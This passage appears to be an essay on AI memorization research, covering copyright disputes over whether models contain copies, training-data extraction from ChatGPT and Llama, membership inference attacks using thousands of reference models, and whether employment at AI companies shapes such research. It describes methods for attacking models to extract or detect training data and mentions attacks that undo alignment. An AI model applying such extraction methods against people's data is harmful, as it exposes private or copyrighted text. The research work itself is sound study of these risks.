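
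This argument rests mostly on definitions, but experiments also support it. At the Vienna workshop, Pawelczyk and colleagues described planting corrupted examples in training data and then applying unlearning methods to remove their effects. None of the methods worked well on both images and text, according to Grimmelmann (2024) in *GenLaw 2024*. Lee's later research on email addresses found that removing data can also expose other people's data.

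Bogen and colleagues expect unlearning to offer limited benefits, and they advise policymakers to treat it as one part of a reasonable effort to comply. That seems right, since the law often requires reasonable care. But filtering a model's output doesn't change its parameters, so if they contain an unlawful copy of the photograph, that copy remains.

### Whether the model is itself a copy

If a model contains a copy of a work in the legal sense, making the model infringes copyright unless a defense such as fair use applies. So does downloading the model to a company server, even if nobody ever prompts it for the work.

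In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. U.S. law defines a copy as an object from which a work "can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". They emphasize the word "can" because a model may produce a memorized passage on one attempt and not on the next. They compare such a model to a probabilistic jukebox, which still holds a song when it plays a different one.

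Taken literally, the argument would apply even to books a language model was not trained on, because the model gives some tiny probability to every possible text. Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore require a probability high enough to rule out coincidence, and they cite the probabilistic measure of extraction that Lee helped develop. A program that chose 50 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a given passage about once in 10²³⁵ attempts, while a memorized passage can appear within a few. Random choice is an easy standard to beat, so a fairer comparison is with a model trained on different text, as in Lee's 2022 experiments.

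The best opposing argument starts from Stout's point about privacy, that a model holds statistical relationships and not records. On this view, the model assembles a passage only in response to a prompt, so the output may infringe, but no copy existed before it. Sometimes the user also supplies much of what makes the copying possible. At Honolulu, Lemley gave the example of someone who types in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* to get the chapters that follow.

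Another objection is practical. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, who spoke in Vienna about court orders to delete models, warned that destroying a system like GPT-4 over a single blog post would be far out of proportion to the harm. A court could find that a model contains a copy without ordering anyone to destroy the model, but judges who see no proportionate remedy may be reluctant to make that finding.

Courts have reached different conclusions about whether a generative model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, which had also appeared in its output. England's High Court held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The two cases involved different laws and different kinds of model, so the rulings do not necessarily conflict. U.S. courts have rejected the broader claim that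 a model is automatically an adaptation of everything in its training data. When Lemley and Cooper reviewed the law in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), U.S. courts had not yet decided whether a model can contain copies. The U.S. Copyright Office has said that anything a model's parameters contain is a fixed copy, though Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no cases.

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a practical approach and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. They call this the most likely result under current law but unsatisfying as policy. Cooper co-wrote both articles but has not necessarily changed position, since the first interprets the statute and the second largely predicts how judges will rule. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these lawsuits, including those against Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic, but he had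 no clients as of July 2026.

Researchers have extracted books from language models, which makes it hard to maintain that models never hold more than general patterns. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues reported in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta lets anyone download, had memorized nearly all of some books, including *Harry Potter*. A post announcing the result said that the model contained copies, but that the post's author did not know whether they were infringing. Further studies in 2026 recovered near-verbatim text, which matters because a copy need not be exact to infringe. These findings apply to some books in some models and don't show that a typical novel is recoverable.

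Lee wrote neither of the two legal articles. She co-authored one of the 2026 studies of near-verbatim text. She also reposted the announcement about Llama, though reposting it is not the same as stating her own view.

Under a test based on ease of extraction, Llama would probably count as containing a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of an obscure novel. Courts would also have to decide whose effort counts. A researcher who has downloaded a model can calculate the probability of any passage, while a customer sees only an app, often with a filter in front of the model. If courts used the customer's effort, a developer could change a model's legal status by adding a filter, without changing the model's parameters.

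## Studying legal risk from inside AI companies

AI developers have a large financial stake in how courts treat memorization, and Lee has worked for them throughout her research career. Since 2025 she has worked at OpenAI, which authors and publishers have sued over its training data.

Law360's *In OpenAI Copyright Case, Court Told, 'Too Many Cooks'* lists suits against OpenAI by the Authors Guild, the New York Times, the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting. They date from September 2023 to June 2024, and all are before Judge Sidney Stein in federal court in New York. The *Times* suit relies directly on memorization. *The Files are in the Computer*, by Cooper and Grimmelmann, reproduces an example in which GPT-4 continued an article about New York taxis for several paragraphs with only scattered changes. OpenAI answered in January 2024 that its models don't typically behave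 this way, and suggested that the newspaper had told the model to regurgitate text or had picked its examples from many attempts. Lee's papers measure how much a model copies and how hard it is to make it copy, both of which are in dispute here.

If judges decide that a model contains copies of books, plaintiffs could seek the destruction of those copies as well as damages, according to The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026). Because Lee works at OpenAI, the company has an interest in what she publishes, though her job there is not evidence that she has any part in its defense.

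### Her move from Google DeepMind

Lee probably moved from Google DeepMind to OpenAI between the spring and early October of 2025. In February 2024 she led a Google DeepMind team called Attack GenAI, according to her slides for a talk that month. On March 5, 2025, she wrote on Bluesky that Carlini was leaving Google DeepMind and "we're feeling big sad about it", which sounds like a colleague's remark. A paper from May 2025 still lists her there, although papers sometimes carry an affiliation that an author has already left. By October 2025 her website listed OpenAI as her employer, though some copies of the site still show older text that calls her a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind.

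Lee has made little of her work at OpenAI public. She describes her subjects as data extraction, attacks that undo a model's alignment, and the legal implications of both, which are much the same subjects she studied at Google. The October 2025 version of her site lists no work done at OpenAI, and the last talk on it is from February 2025. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), which describes two OpenAI models that anyone can download, does not list her as a contributor, but she may not have joined the company when it came out in August 2025. She co-wrote one of the 2026 studies of near-verbatim copying, but papers often appear well after the work behind them.

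Her closest collaborators now work at different institutions. Christopher Choquette-Choo, who helped her extract training data from ChatGPT, also went from Google DeepMind to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He now works on its Alignment team, according to MATS, a training program for AI-safety researchers. He previously led privacy and security evaluations for Google's most advanced models. Carlini moved to Anthropic. Grimmelmann is still at Cornell, where he holds a named chair in digital and information law.

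Cooper was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research and is now an assistant professor of computer science at Yale. According to Cooper's Microsoft profile, much of Cooper's policy and legal work happens through the GenLaw Center. So both of the center's founders have worked for large AI companies while studying the law that applies to those companies.

### What a company makes possible

Some privacy research costs more than a university can easily afford. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examines how well an outsider can tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Copyright owners often need to find this out about their own work before anything else. Lee was one of the paper's sixteen authors, eight of whom were at Google DeepMind.

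The strongest attacks compare the tested model with many reference models, some trained on the text and some not. If the tested model predicts the text about as well as the reference models trained on it, and better than the others, the text was probably in its training data. The team trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on samples of C4. They scored each attack by the chance that it ranked a random training text above a random text outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

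When models were trained in the usual way, with one pass over a suitable amount of data, the best attack score was 0.699, against a model with 85 million parameters. The score against the largest model was only 0.553. Repetition again made a difference, as the attack's score rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

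Developers might well like the main result, since it suggests that outsiders will usually struggle to prove that a particular text was in the training data. But researchers who only wanted to reassure people could have used an attack that needs less computation and often does no better than guessing. This team used the more demanding attack and looked for conditions in which it worked better, which counts in favor of the insiders. They also trained 4,000 models for the study, which outsiders probably would not have done.

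Outsiders can do more when a developer releases its training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. They criticize earlier studies, including some of Lee's, for omitting comparisons with unseen text or treating them as an informal check. Lee is not among the nine authors, two of whom work at Google.

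The danger is that a capable model can produce text it never saw. Earlier researchers had demonstrated one extraction method on a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The team repeated that success with Llama 2, then used the same method to get the model to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after its training ended. Their remedy is to score a passage by the probability that the model generates it, and then to score *N* comparable passages that the model cannot have seen. The test statistic is

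*p* = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1).

If 4 of 999 unseen passages do as well as the suspect one, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A researcher who claims memorization only when *p* is 0.5% or less will wrongly claim it for at most 0.5% of unseen passages, provided that the passages are comparable.

The correction can lower or raise estimates of memorization. On Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 completed unseen ten-token endings about 24% as often as endings from its training data, so studies that use very short passages can badly overstate memorization. But with 50-token endings from books, a probability as low as one in 10²⁷ could be enough to show that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a passage, even if nobody could run enough queries to see the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues would call such a passage memorized but not extractable. Developers would welcome the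 narrower meaning of "extractable", and copyright plaintiffs would welcome evidence that models memorize more than anyone can extract, so it would be hard to infer the authors' employers from these findings.

In *A Case Study*, Lee (2024) proposed a standardized framework for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The talk was part of an effort to help NIST, the U.S. government's standards institute, write guidelines. In her slides, Lee notes that methods and definitions can carry over from one test to another, unlike interpretations. Agreed definitions would help outsiders check a company's figures. Carlini has also urged caution about drawing legal conclusions from technical findings on memorization, in a March 2025 article that Cooper and Grimmelmann cite.

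### What a company can hold back

Carlini also provides the best evidence for the critics. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years because its leadership no longer supported the kind of security and privacy research he did. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He wanted research on security flaws to be open by default, and papers free of "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief".

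He kept the details of his complaints private, so his account doesn't show that Google suppressed or altered any particular result. He praised his colleagues and immediate managers. In a post about his departure, Lee expressed sadness but didn't address his complaints. Still, he co-wrote many of the papers she is known for, and he was describing the review process at the company where they both worked.

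Review of this kind can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a team finishes ten reassuring studies and ten damaging ones, and the company approves nine of the reassuring studies and five of the damaging ones. Readers see fourteen papers, of which 36% are damaging, although half of the finished studies were. Researchers may also learn which projects are hard to get approved and stop proposing them. Readers could not detect either effect from the published papers alone.

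Yet Carlini went to another AI company, Anthropic. He had potential funders for a security nonprofit and briefly considered a university, but he thought he could do the most good where people were training large models, because he could influence the models' design before release. He also believed that Anthropic treated safety research as something to publish. He acknowledged receiving assurances that other people might not get, and he planned to reconsider after a year, writing, "Never trust a company completely." His choice supports the case for working inside a company, but it depended partly on bargaining power that a junior researcher would lack.

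Lee's groups published unwelcome findings, but the best-known ones were unwelcome mainly to someone other than her employer. She worked for Google when she helped attack GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which are OpenAI's models. The duplicates in C4 are a better example of a finding unwelcome to Google, because its researchers had built that dataset and Lee had worked on the project that produced it. But a flaw in a public research dataset is less awkward for a company than private data leaking from a product it sells.

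### The argument over disclosure

Critics of industry influence have often focused on undisclosed funding. The Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc* (2017) accused Google of paying scholars millions of dollars to produce hundreds of papers that supported its policy interests. Google called the report "highly misleading" and said it required the academics it funded to disclose the money, according to Fortune (2017). One scholar conceded he should have disclosed his sponsorship. Another, Daniel Crane of the University of Michigan, had declined Google's support for a paper opposing antitrust regulation of search engines because he thought such funding interfered with objective research.

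That dispute came six years before GenLaw and was unrelated to it, but a similar one later involved Lee's collaborators. On April 26, 2024, Bloomberg ran a story headlined "Advocates Urge Law Journal to Disclose Microsoft, Google Ties". Price (2024) added the headline in *Preprint* as an update to a library-news item about *The Files are in the Computer*. Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote that essay without Lee, though they cite her work and thank her along with more than two dozen others.

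The March 2025 version of *The Files are in the Computer* describes such ties more fully. According to its author note, Cooper joined Microsoft Research after completing the essay and before its official publication. The note also gives special thanks to two people in Google DeepMind's legal department for "extensive discussion". Readers of an essay about copyright and AI should know both facts, whether or not the advocates prompted the note.

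The essay's conclusions are still awkward for the companies. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it, that developers' choices affect how much a model memorizes, and that users who write hostile prompts don't create the copy. Microsoft is a defendant in the *Times* case, and its lawyers are unlikely to have asked for these arguments. Conversations with a company's lawyers could still affect what an essay leaves out, and this one takes no position on how courts should decide the pending cases.

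Disclosure is a smaller problem in Lee's own work, because her papers name her employer beside her name. The 2025 study of membership inference, for example, lists Google DeepMind as the employer of half its authors. Readers still can't tell whether the company held back a companion paper.

### What would show an effect

The most useful evidence would be a record from Google or OpenAI of how many privacy and copyright papers its researchers submitted for approval, how many it refused or delayed, and what changes it asked for. If the company took longer to approve damaging papers than reassuring ones of similar quality, or refused them more often, that would be strong evidence of influence. Similar treatment would be evidence against influence, although the record would omit studies that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

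Lee's move to OpenAI offers a rougher test of whether working for an AI company softens research. At Google she helped show that ChatGPT would reproduce its training data. If she and her colleagues now publish equally specific results about OpenAI's current products, with numbers that outsiders can check, it will be much harder to argue that the job has softened her research. If they publish nothing, that would be harder to interpret, because she may be fixing problems before release. Carlini notes that every company has security staff who improve products and don't publish. If Lee is doing such work, outside tests should find that later models leak less than earlier ones under the same attack.

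Independent researchers can also repeat company studies on models with public training data. If they kept finding more leakage than company teams did with the same method, that would suggest bias in how those teams run or report their experiments. Matching results would show that the published work is sound, but they wouldn't reveal what a company had declined to publish. Finding that out would require approval records or testimony from people who had been through the approval process, and so far Carlini has given only a general account.
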